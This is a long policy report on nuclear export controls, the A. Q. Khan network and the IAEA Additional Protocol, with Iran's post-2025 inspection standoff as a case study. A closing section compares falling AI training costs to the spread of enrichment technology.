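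| Date | Main change to the Zangger Committee's list |
|---|---|
| September 1974 | General entry for enrichment equipment |
| December 1978 | A few specific enrichment items; plants for making heavy water |
| February 1984 | Detailed entries for gas centrifuges and the equipment around them |
| February 1990 | Detailed entries for gaseous diffusion |
| April 1994 | Entries for laser, electromagnetic, chemical and other enrichment methods |
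| March 2000 | Plants that convert uranium into other chemical forms |
| February 2008 | Valves for centrifuge plants |
| November 2025 | Changes to the heavy-water entries |

The members added the centrifuge entries in early 1984, nearly ten years after Khan took his copies of the designs to Pakistan. By then he was already offering centrifuges to Libya. Fifteen governments from both sides of the Cold War, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the two German states, sent the IAEA the same letter in January and February, with most copies dated 24 January. They explained that changes in nuclear technology had made a clarification desirable. The letter appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding Export of Nuclear Material* (1984).

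The governments admitted in an explanatory note that the list would be hard to apply to some parts. The spinning parts of a centrifuge need strong materials and very precise manufacture, so an order for them stands out. Several important parts do not spin, and the governments described these as "not difficult to fabricate" and made from ordinary enough materials, so an official could not expect to recognise them by their quality. The governments suggested checking the quantity ordered instead, because a plant needs so many of each part that the number can reveal what the buyer intends to build.

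Officials can use this clue only if they see the whole order. Khan's associates split Libya's order among workshops in several countries, and the Malaysian factory shipped its share in batches, with papers that did not name the final customer. Malaysia also belonged to neither group of suppliers, so its officials were not bound by either group's rules.

The 1994 revision was the committee's largest expansion. It added detailed entries for enrichment with magnets, lasers, chemical exchange and several other processes. Inspectors had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had tried to enrich uranium with magnets as well as centrifuges. Few outsiders had expected another country to revive the magnetic method, because the United States had used it at Oak Ridge in the 1940s and then abandoned it as wasteful. The factories that turn uranium into hexafluoride, the gas that every centrifuge plant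 depends on, did not get their own section until 2000.

Members can also narrow the list. In November 2025 they changed the entries for heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and lets some reactors run on natural uranium. According to the covering letter in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), the list now covers exports of heavy water only if they are for use in a reactor. The members also added three production processes and removed one type of measuring instrument because it is not designed especially for heavy-water plants. They did not change the enrichment entries. Each government kept the right to control goods that are not on the list, as it had in 1984.

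### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the dual-use list

India's nuclear test in 1974 led to the second group. India had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026), the test exposed a gap in the export rules. In 1975 seven governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany) met in London to discuss it. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not belong to the Zangger Committee, so the new group included a major supplier that the committee lacked.

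The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first guidelines in 1978. They included a trigger list much like the committee's but also covered know-how, which the treaty's supply rule does not mention. Under the guidelines, as printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992), a buyer of enrichment technology had to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it started up within at least the next twenty years. Every such plant was treated as a copy, so the supplier did not have to prove that the buyer had copied anything. But the rule depended on a contract. Khan had taken his designs without one, so Pakistan had made the Dutch no promise about the plants it built with them.

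The group was inactive between 1978 and 1991, according to its own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). During those years Pakistan completed its enrichment plant, Khan's associates sold designs to Iran, and Iraq began its secret programme. The guidelines stayed in force, but nobody revised them to match what buyers were doing.

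Iraq's purchases led the group to resume its work. The account refers only to a treaty member with a secret weapons programme, but Iraq is the only state that fits. Iraq had bought ordinary industrial goods that no nuclear list covered and used them to make items that were on the trigger list. At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the members agreed on a second list for dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a weapons programme or an uninspected nuclear plant.

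Unlike the trigger list, which is illustrative and can be applied to any item especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, the dual-use list is definitive and covers only the goods it describes. The members kept its descriptions narrow and included only goods they considered both "significant" and "controllable", because a vague entry for machine tools or pumps would have forced officials to examine a large part of the world's trade in machinery. This leaves a gap. Controlling a product made in many countries may do little good, but a buyer can still use that product for the same purpose as a listed one.

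At the Warsaw meeting, members also agreed to notify one another when they refuse an export of dual-use goods, and to consult the member that refused before approving the same transfer. Without this rule, a buyer whom one government had refused could try a company in another country.

The supplier states also made safeguards on all of a state's nuclear activities a condition for new sales of trigger-list goods to states without nuclear weapons. A state outside the treaty could no longer buy equipment for one inspected plant while running another in secret. This was a large change for Pakistan, India and Israel, which had refused inspection of all their nuclear activities. The condition did not help against a treaty member that hid part of its programme, because that state had already accepted the required safeguards on paper.

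### Responses to the Khan network

The exposure of Khan's network in 2003 and 2004 gave governments new reasons to doubt that longer lists would be enough, since the Malaysian factory had broken no law. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all rule to its guidelines. Under such a rule, a government can stop an export of unlisted goods if the buyer intends, or may intend, to use them in a nuclear weapons programme.

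A catch-all rule bases export decisions on the buyer rather than the goods. It would have given Dutch officials the legal power to stop companies from shipping rotor tubes to Pakistan in the 1970s. The rule works only if officials know who the real customer is, and Khan's associates tried to hide that by sending goods through Dubai. Intelligence agencies often know more than licensing offices, but they may not want to reveal what they know, as with the Malaysian factory.

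The Nuclear Suppliers Group could only advise governments that had not joined it. In April 2004, two months after Khan's televised confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. It requires states to pass and enforce laws against helping terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also control exports of related materials and check who will end up using them. The group welcomed the resolution and now recommends its own lists to governments that need ready-made rules.

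Resolution 1540 addressed a gap in the nuclear weapons treaties, which bind governments, whereas Khan's suppliers were companies. Some governments have since passed laws to control such companies' exports, as Malaysia did in 2010. But the resolution contains no list of goods and sets no penalty for states that do nothing. It created a committee to collect reports and help governments draft laws. A small country with few customs officers can satisfy the committee by passing a law long before its officers can recognise a centrifuge part. Some governments also objected that the Security Council's fifteen members had made law for every other country.

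In 2005 the suppliers agreed to sell trigger-list goods only to countries with effective export controls. They also agreed on a procedure for suspending nuclear trade with a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. The export-control condition gives governments that want nuclear equipment a practical reason to do what Resolution 1540 requires, an incentive the Council's committee could not provide. That incentive is weaker for a trading centre that does not buy reactors.

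#### Stopping shipments

Licensing can only stop a shipment before it leaves. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003, deals with goods already on the way. It followed a December 2002 incident in which Spanish sailors boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the cargo continue because it found no legal ground for keeping missiles that Yemen had bought.

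The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget. Eleven governments started it, and more than 100 have since endorsed its principles, though China has not joined. Participants pledge to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, to ask suspicious aircraft to land, and to consider letting other governments board ships that fly their flag. The United States also made agreements with Liberia and Panama, where a large share of the world's merchant ships are registered, that set out how to request permission to board. None of this gives a navy a new right to stop a foreign ship on the high seas without consent.

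The *BBC China*, the German-owned ship that carried the Malaysian parts towards Libya, became the initiative's most famous case. The Bush administration credited the initiative with the seizure, but a former American official later said that the operation had been separate from it. The operation depended on intelligence about one cargo. Countries had cooperated to stop ships before 2003, so it is hard to tell how many seizures the initiative added.

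### Controls on know-how and on selling enrichment plants

Drawings and training were harder to control, because they can cross a border without passing through customs. The suppliers' 1992 guidelines defined controlled enrichment technology as "technical data in physical form". This covered blueprints or, later, the compact disks that Libya received, but not a lecture, a telephone call or the training that Khan's associates gave Libyan staff. The suppliers now control technology and software for every type of item on the trigger list, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group offers governments a good-practice guide on intangible transfers, which involve no physical goods.

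The 1992 definition also excluded anything available to the public, such as the contents of books and journals. Suppliers had little choice, but the exemption means that a government can no longer control information once someone publishes it, as Khan's laboratory did with some details of its centrifuges.

Member governments sometimes want to sell enrichment plants for making fuel. Until 2011 the guidelines called only for restraint and a promise from the buyer not to enrich above 20% without the supplier's consent. The members then agreed on detailed criteria, which the chairman sent to the IAEA in July 2011. Under the criteria in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), a buyer should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully comply with it, have no serious open question about its safeguards, adhere to the group's guidelines, and report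 to the Security Council on its export controls.

The buyer should also have an Additional Protocol in force. The members allowed an alternative for states that belong to a regional nuclear accounting system and have suitable agreements with the IAEA. Argentina and Brazil, both members of the group, run such a system and had not accepted the protocol. Since the group decides by consensus, either could have blocked a text that shut it out.

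The remaining terms deal with copying. A supplier should, as far as practicable, avoid sharing the knowledge needed to design and manufacture the machines. It should also deliver equipment on terms that do not allow the buyer to reproduce it. Under this arrangement, often called a "black box", the buyer can run the plant and produce fuel but depends on the seller for replacement machines. The supplier should also make sure that the buyer's security is at least as good as its own, a sensible rule after the lapses at Almelo. Partners developing a new enrichment method may share their knowledge with one another, but the black-box rule applies to sales once they are ready to deploy a prototype. In 2024 the members reviewed the paragraph on new methods and left it unchanged, as the Argentine diplomat Tropepi reported in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026).

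The United States led the effort to agree on these criteria, and the main test of them is now its agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed in July 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for stricter controls, the agreement could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium up to 20% and does not require an Additional Protocol. It relies instead on a separate agreement between the two countries, which adds checks only at declared sites where they cooperate. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, has threatened to acquire nuclear weapons if Iran does.

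Signing the agreement did not in itself break the guidelines, which apply when a supplier authorises a transfer. Washington could still insist on the protocol before it sends any enrichment equipment. If it did not, the other members could protest but not stop the sale, because the group does not decide on licences collectively. They would then find it harder to refuse a similar request from one of their own customers.

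### What the controls achieved

Nobody has a good measure of how long export controls have delayed nuclear programmes, because nobody knows how fast those programmes would have gone without them. There is better evidence that the controls harmed buyers. Libya's officials felt overcharged, Iran received defective machines, and neither could complain to the manufacturer. A lawful customer of Urenco would have had a warranty and engineers to install the plant. The controls did not cause all of these problems, since Khan's associates might have cheated their customers anyway, but they left those customers with few other sellers.

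The controls also helped governments to detect nuclear programmes. When a company applies to export a listed item, its government learns who wants the item, and if it refuses the application it can warn other supplier states by sending them a notice. States with an Additional Protocol report their exports of trigger-list goods to the IAEA, so inspectors can check whether the buyer declared them. This works best when the buyer needs something unusual, like the electrical equipment that alerted Britain to Pakistan's purchases.

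Buyers responded by ordering goods that were less finished. When governments controlled complete centrifuges, Pakistan bought components. Iraq bought general industrial goods and made the components itself, and Libya ordered an entire workshop. Each step left the buyer with more work to do without help, and engineers in Libya and Iran often could not do it. This is probably the strongest argument for widening the lists, since controls hinder programmes that lack tacit knowledge the most.

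The same pressure can eventually lead a state to do without foreign suppliers. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, so adding centrifuge parts to export lists now affects it much less than it would have in 1987. This fits Kemp's view that export controls can slow a determined state but cannot stop it.

The revisions were also less effective because they came late. Suppliers agreed on guidelines after India's test, a dual-use list after Iraq's secret programme and a catch-all rule after Khan's confession. Some delay is unavoidable, since governments can seldom justify restrictions on a trade that has caused no trouble. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has tried to shorten the delay. A review from 2010 to 2013 produced 54 amendments, and a standing group of technical experts now advises on new technology. But each member can still choose to apply a change when the group announces it after its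 annual meeting or wait for the IAEA's official edition, which comes out every three years. Until then, a company in one member state may need a licence for goods that a competitor in another can sell freely.

Many developing countries object to the lists for a different reason. The treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, but a group of sellers they did not choose sets the conditions. Treaty members have raised this at their review conferences for decades. In 1990 a committee of the conference asked the Zangger Committee to make sure its rules did not hamper peaceful programmes. In 2022 the chair of the equivalent committee proposed language on the right of developing states to "full access" to nuclear equipment and information, but the conference ended without an agreed document.

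The exception for India made the complaint harder to answer. India has never joined the treaty, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to its test. In 2008 the group allowed its members to sell nuclear goods to India's civilian plants under safeguards. In return, India had promised to separate its civilian and military plants, continue its pause in testing and accept an Additional Protocol. Supporters could point to those commitments, but states that had renounced nuclear weapons to join the treaty could fairly ask what advantage they had gained over India.

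The suppliers reply that most of them also import much of their nuclear material and equipment, and have to give the same assurances as everyone else. They also say that they have refused very few treaty members, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the members keep their discussions confidential. A count of refusals would also leave out governments that never applied because they expected to be refused.

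## How the Additional Protocol extended inspections to undeclared sites

Export controls can slow the building of a secret enrichment plant, but they do not show other governments whether a state has one. Until the 1990s, inspectors had few means of finding out. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model text, gives the IAEA more information about a state and lets inspectors visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. The agency's members wrote it because Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while inspectors were regularly visiting the country.

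### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. About twice a year, inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check the fuel of its research reactors, and the fuel matched Iraq's records. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at the same centre. Routine inspections did not extend to those buildings, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

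Most of Iraq's effort went into separating isotopes with magnets, while a second team worked on a centrifuge with help from German engineers. The engineers, who had worked for a German centrifuge manufacturer, brought design documents for Urenco machines, found firms to supply parts and travelled to Iraq to help correct faults. A German court later convicted one of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason. When the Gulf War began, Iraq was building a factory to make more centrifuges but had not yet run a cascade.

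Iraq's leaders also had a quicker plan. After their army invaded Kuwait in August 1990, they ordered scientists to take the highly enriched fuel from the inspected reactors and turn it into a single bomb. The scientists would have had to finish before inspectors noticed the fuel was missing. Allied bombing ended the attempt.

The secret programme came to light because Iraq lost the war and the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 obliged it to declare its nuclear work and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. Iraq at first admitted very little. In June, soldiers kept inspectors out of a site while lorries drove away with equipment for magnetic separation. When the inspectors tried to photograph the convoy, the soldiers fired into the air. Iraq acknowledged its enrichment work the next month, but it concealed much of the German help until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's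 son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The government then handed over many documents and claimed that he had hidden them on his farm.

Even with almost unlimited rights in defeated Iraq, inspectors took more than four years to get a reasonably full account of its centrifuge programme. No government would accept such rights voluntarily, so the reformers had to find more modest powers that might still have raised suspicions about Iraq before the war.

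### The reforms of the 1990s

Safeguards agreements had always allowed the IAEA to request a special inspection beyond declared sites if it thought a state's information was inadequate. Before 1991 the agency had never used this power to search for a hidden plant, and it had little basis for a request because it relied mainly on the state's own reports. In February 1992 the IAEA's governing board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places. The agency also became more willing to use intelligence from its member states.

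The Board also moved up the deadline for reporting a new plant. The original rule, known as Code 3.1, normally required design information only 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, as the IAEA noted in its June 2026 report on Iran. A government could therefore lawfully nearly finish an enrichment plant before reporting it. The modified rule requires the information as soon as the government decides to build.

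North Korea soon refused a special inspection. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of samples from its reprocessing plant pointed to several occasions. In February 1993, after the United States had shown the Board satellite photographs of two sites, the agency asked to inspect them because it suspected that they held reprocessing waste. North Korea said no and announced that it would leave the treaty. A special inspection was close to a public accusation, and a state with something to hide could refuse it. Inspectors needed a more routine kind of access that they could use often, before a dispute became serious.

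The agency's staff worked on this in a project called Programme 93+2, because it began in 1993 and was meant to take two years. In 1995, the Board approved the proposals that existing agreements already allowed, and inspectors began taking environmental samples at declared plants. The other proposals needed new consent from each state. A committee of member governments negotiated these measures in 1996 and 1997, and several states with large civilian nuclear industries resisted, fearing extra work and the loss of commercial secrets. The Board approved the resulting model protocol in May 1997, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/540. Each state that accepts it signs its own protocol based on the model.

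### What a state declares

| Subject | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work that uses nuclear material | Also research on the fuel cycle without nuclear material, if the state funds, authorises or controls it |
| Centrifuge manufacture | No duty to declare | Where firms make rotors or assemble centrifuges, and on what scale |
| Nuclear sites | Facilities and the material in them | Every building on the site, with its use and contents |
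| Uranium supply | Material pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Also mines and the plants that concentrate ore |
| Exports of listed equipment | Voluntary reports | Reports every three months |
| Plans | New facilities | Also general plans for the next ten years |

South Korea's protocol entered into force in February 2004, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. While preparing its first declaration, which had to cover research, the government learned that scientists at a state institute had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium with lasers in 2000. It told the IAEA in August 2004. The amount was far too small for a weapon, but an inspector checking only nuclear material accounts would have had no reason to ask about the experiment.

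Although a government will not declare a secret programme, the declarations make one harder to hide, because a false declaration has to agree with everything else the agency knows, including satellite images, published research and what inspectors saw on earlier visits. An unexplained building on a nuclear site used to be outside the inspectors' remit. Under the protocol, the state must say what the building is for, and inspectors can visit it.

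#### How export reports and declarations check each other

The export reports give the agency information that the suspected state does not control. Suppose a company ships centrifuge equipment between two states that have protocols. The exporting government tells the IAEA what the goods are, the quantity, where the buyer will use them and when they left. The agency can then ask the importing government to confirm the shipment, and compare both accounts with the importing state's declarations. If that state has declared no enrichment work, or the goods are not at the stated address, inspectors can raise the specific inconsistency and request access to the place named in the report.

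Khan's trade would have exposed several weaknesses in this check. The protocol obliges a state to declare the manufacture of rotors and the assembly of centrifuges, but the Malaysian factory made only stationary parts. Malaysia would have had to report the exports if the parts matched the protocol's equipment list, yet its own nuclear experts could not confidently identify them. The duty to report exports also covers only equipment on the trigger list, not the suppliers' later dual-use list. The protocol's copy of the trigger list dates from the mid-1990s and changes only when the IAEA's board amends it, while the supplier groups revise theirs more often. A state that makes its centrifuges at home, as Iran now does, leaves no foreign records.

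### Access and environmental sampling

Under the protocol, visits beyond routine inspections are called complementary access. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' written notice and state a reason. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice. The state may explain an inconsistency before inspectors request access, unless the agency thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Inspectors may not use these visits to check declarations mechanically, one after another. This limit reassured governments with hundreds of declared buildings.

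The protocol gives inspectors limited access, not the right to go anywhere at any time that supporters sometimes describe. A state can keep inspectors from seeing commercial secrets or sensitive designs, for example by covering equipment. At an undeclared place, inspectors may at first take only environmental samples, and they can use other methods if the results do not settle the question. A state that cannot admit them has to make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them in another way, such as by giving access to a neighbouring place. Military bases have no general exemption, but a government that wants to delay an inspection can argue over access.

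Environmental sampling works because handling uranium releases tiny particles that settle on floors, walls and machinery, and some remain after cleaning. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, where analysts measure the isotopes in individual particles. The proportions show whether the uranium has been enriched and to what level. A single sample can therefore contradict a state's claim to have handled only natural uranium, even if inspectors never find the original material.

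Iran's Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, is the best-known example of an undeclared site. Iran at first told the IAEA that it had not used nuclear material there. It refused to let inspectors take samples in early 2003, and it had rebuilt part of the premises by the time they did so that August. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop.

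Sampling has two important limits. First, particles can travel on equipment. Inspectors took more than a year to assess Iran's explanation that the highly enriched particles had come from Pakistan on used machines. Second, inspectors have to know where to sample. The model text allows sampling across a wide area to look for plants nobody has located, but only after the Board has approved the technique. Centrifuge plants leak so little that this would require a very dense network of samples.

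### Judging a whole state

Under a safeguards agreement alone, the IAEA mainly reports whether a state's declared material is where it should be. With a protocol, its analysts can combine declarations, inspection results, trade reports and satellite images to assess whether the state might be hiding anything. If they find no sign of diversion or undeclared work, the agency concludes that all the state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that the IAEA considers its information and access sufficient for this conclusion only where both agreements are in force.

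After such a finding, the agency can inspect declared facilities less often, because a state that diverted low-enriched uranium would need a hidden plant to turn it into weapons material, and inspectors have looked for signs of one. The prospect of fewer inspections has made the protocol more attractive to states with many reactors.

The wider judgement is useful because it draws on more than counts of fuel rods, but some governments distrust it for the same reason. Deciding which states deserve closer attention involves intelligence from other governments and the analysts' own sense of what is plausible, which leaves more room for opinion than counting does. After the agency extended this approach to more states, Russia and others objected that it could become political. The agency replied that it would judge every state by the same technical criteria. Neither side can easily prove its point,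 because the evaluations are confidential. Even a favourable conclusion means only that inspectors found nothing with the access they had.

### Iran under the protocol, 2003 to 2021

Iran has applied the protocol twice, for a little over seven years in all, but has never ratified it. It signed on 18 December 2003, after inspectors found its undeclared enrichment work, and began applying the protocol provisionally pending ratification. It stopped in February 2006, when the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Because the protocol had never entered into force for Iran, the government could argue that it was withdrawing a voluntary concession. The Security Council later called on Iran to resume applying the protocol and to ratify it.

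In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence agencies had already found the plant, and the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery a few days later. Iran claimed it had not reported the plant late, because it had told the agency in 2007 that it was returning to the original Code 3.1. The IAEA answered that a state cannot drop the modified rule on its own.

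Iran began applying the protocol again on 16 January 2016, under the nuclear deal it had reached with six powers the year before. The deal went further than the protocol by letting inspectors monitor workshops that made centrifuge parts and follow uranium from the mines. It also set up a procedure to settle disputes over access within 24 days, a deadline the protocol lacks. The negotiators thus treated the protocol as too weak for a state that already knew how to build centrifuges.

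The agency used its access after the United States left the deal in 2018. In 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at an undeclared site in Tehran. In January 2020 they asked to visit two more sites. Iran should have let them in within a day but refused until August. Samples from both sites also contained uranium particles. The particles probably came from work done many years earlier, but they raised the question of where the material was now.

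Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, under a law that its parliament had passed to press for relief from American sanctions. It stopped applying modified Code 3.1 the same day, and is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply it. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that Iran had sent no updated declarations under the protocol and allowed no complementary access since February 2021. Inspectors continued to visit declared plants and measure the uranium there, but could no longer give credible assurance that Iran had no enriched uranium elsewhere.

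### What inspectors can see after the strikes

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites since 2019 broke its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency maintains that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

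The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60% uranium. No other state without nuclear weapons has produced uranium at that level. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, believed in March 2026 that a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

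Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA believes the June 2025 attacks did not affect 13 of them. Three of the 13 are units of the Bushehr plant, the only place inspectors entered in the reporting period to June 2026. Damage to buildings cannot explain why the other ten stayed closed to inspectors. Bushehr is also among the least worrying facilities, since it is a nuclear power station that runs on Russian fuel.

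The enrichment plant at Isfahan worries the agency most. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, the day the bombing started. In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. If Iran had been applying the modified Code 3.1, it would have had to submit the design when it decided to build the plant.

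In early 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. In March, after the United States and Israel had attacked again, they showed damage at the entrance to the main plant at Natanz. The images cannot show what the vehicles carried or what is underground. The agency also has no current count of Iran's centrifuges, because it has been shut out of the workshops since February 2021.

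Attempts to restore inspections have failed several times. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a new resolution that again called on Iran to apply the Additional Protocol in full (IAEA, 2025). In June 2026 the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium on site, with the IAEA watching. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of the November report.

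The Board then referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on the September resolution, complained that Iran had not admitted inspectors to any nuclear facility since the Board's June appeal. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September and October, but Iran refused them access everywhere else.

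Iran's stated reason for refusing inspections is the threat of further attacks. It told the IAEA that inspections could not resume "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed" (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, 2026). On 29 November, Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear programme, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he had not named the attackers in the terms Iran wanted. Western governments do not accept Iran's argument. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, Reuters, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections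 resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026).

Iran's security argument has some force, since an inspector's report on where it keeps its uranium could help someone choose targets. The same argument would also suit a government that wanted to hide the material. The agency's November report is consistent with both possibilities, because the agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no uranium but this is not evidence that it had diverted any. Even if inspectors returned, they would struggle to explain a shortfall, because they have no unbroken record of where the material went, and some of it might be under rubble or in a building they don't know about.

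Iran abandoned the protocol in 2021, which ended the search for undeclared work. Its refusals since the strikes have also removed most of the older accounting system that the search relied on. The protocol adds rights to a safeguards agreement but contains no means of enforcing either.

### The states outside the protocol

At the end of 2024, 143 states had an Additional Protocol in force. Of these, 137 were states without nuclear weapons, or 73% of the 188 such states that the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counts. Of the other 51 states without nuclear weapons, 47 had a safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, and four had neither. The remaining six protocols belong to the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India, which can all exclude their military work from inspection.

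Several countries in Khan's supply chain have joined the Additional Protocol. Libya signed in March 2004, the day after the Board approved its text, and the United Arab Emirates brought its protocol into force in 2010. Malaysia signed in November 2005, but nineteen years later it was one of twelve states, including Iran, that had signed without bringing the protocol into force.

Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela do not appear on the IAEA list. The absence of Argentina and Brazil is the most awkward because both have developed enrichment. They argue that their joint inspection system, under which each has checked the other since the early 1990s, already provides enough assurance. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 it put screens around its centrifuges during a dispute with the agency. Its 2008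 defence strategy also rejected further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament.

Egypt refuses to take on new obligations while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saudi Arabia has treated its consent as something to bargain with, and an agreement with Washington that does not require the protocol gives it less reason to concede. Syria had a more direct motive under its previous government. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building Israel had destroyed in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. Syria had let inspectors visit the site once, in 2008, after clearing it. Venezuela has hardly any nuclear industry, so its absence from the protocol matters much less.

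For a state with nothing to hide, the protocol requires only some paperwork and an occasional visit, so its acceptance by more than a hundred such states is weak evidence of its power. But because these states have opened themselves to scrutiny, inspectors can spend less time on them and concentrate on the rest. A state with an advanced programme that stays outside the protocol also has to explain why.

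### Attempts to make the protocol compulsory

In February 2004, a week after Khan's confession, President Bush proposed that suppliers sell equipment for civilian nuclear programmes only to states that had signed the protocol. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to consider whether a buyer had a protocol. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never adopted Bush's proposal as a general rule, and its 2011 criteria apply only to enrichment and to reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

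Some suppliers require buyers to have an Additional Protocol. Australia does so before it sells uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, and the United States made a protocol a condition of its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United Arab Emirates. But Russia is building power reactors in Egypt, which has no Additional Protocol. A buyer that rejects the protocol can therefore turn to another supplier, which is the problem that led supplier states to form their groups.

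The treaty's members could have declared the protocol part of the normal standard for safeguards at their review conference in New York, which opened on 27 April 2026, but the conference failed to agree on a final document. The two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had failed too, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). The 2026 conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had put forward four versions of a draft, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) lists the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme among the points in dispute, and quotes Viet as calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

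The 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the last to agree on a full final document. The parties encouraged every state to bring an additional protocol into force, but recorded that the choice was each state's sovereign decision. A government can still refuse the protocol without violating the treaty.

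## How the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls

The centrifuge allowed states that could not have built a diffusion plant to enrich uranium. The cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of performance is also falling. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use these examples in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, and conclude that cheaper training spreads capabilities to more developers, while the biggest spenders usually stay ahead.

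Estimates suggest that the training compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of between about 3 and 60 each year. A developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would need about four years to match today's best models at the slowest estimated rate, and little more than one year at the fastest.

### Access and performance effects

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions. Hardware converts money into compute, so an investment of i buys b = H(i) operations. Algorithms convert that compute into performance p = A(b), so p = A(H(i)). Both conversions improve over time. Between 2006 and 2021, chips for machine learning doubled their operations per dollar about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet result about every nine months.

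Any such improvement has an access effect, as more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, as the same budget buys higher performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an example of the performance effect. It took the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

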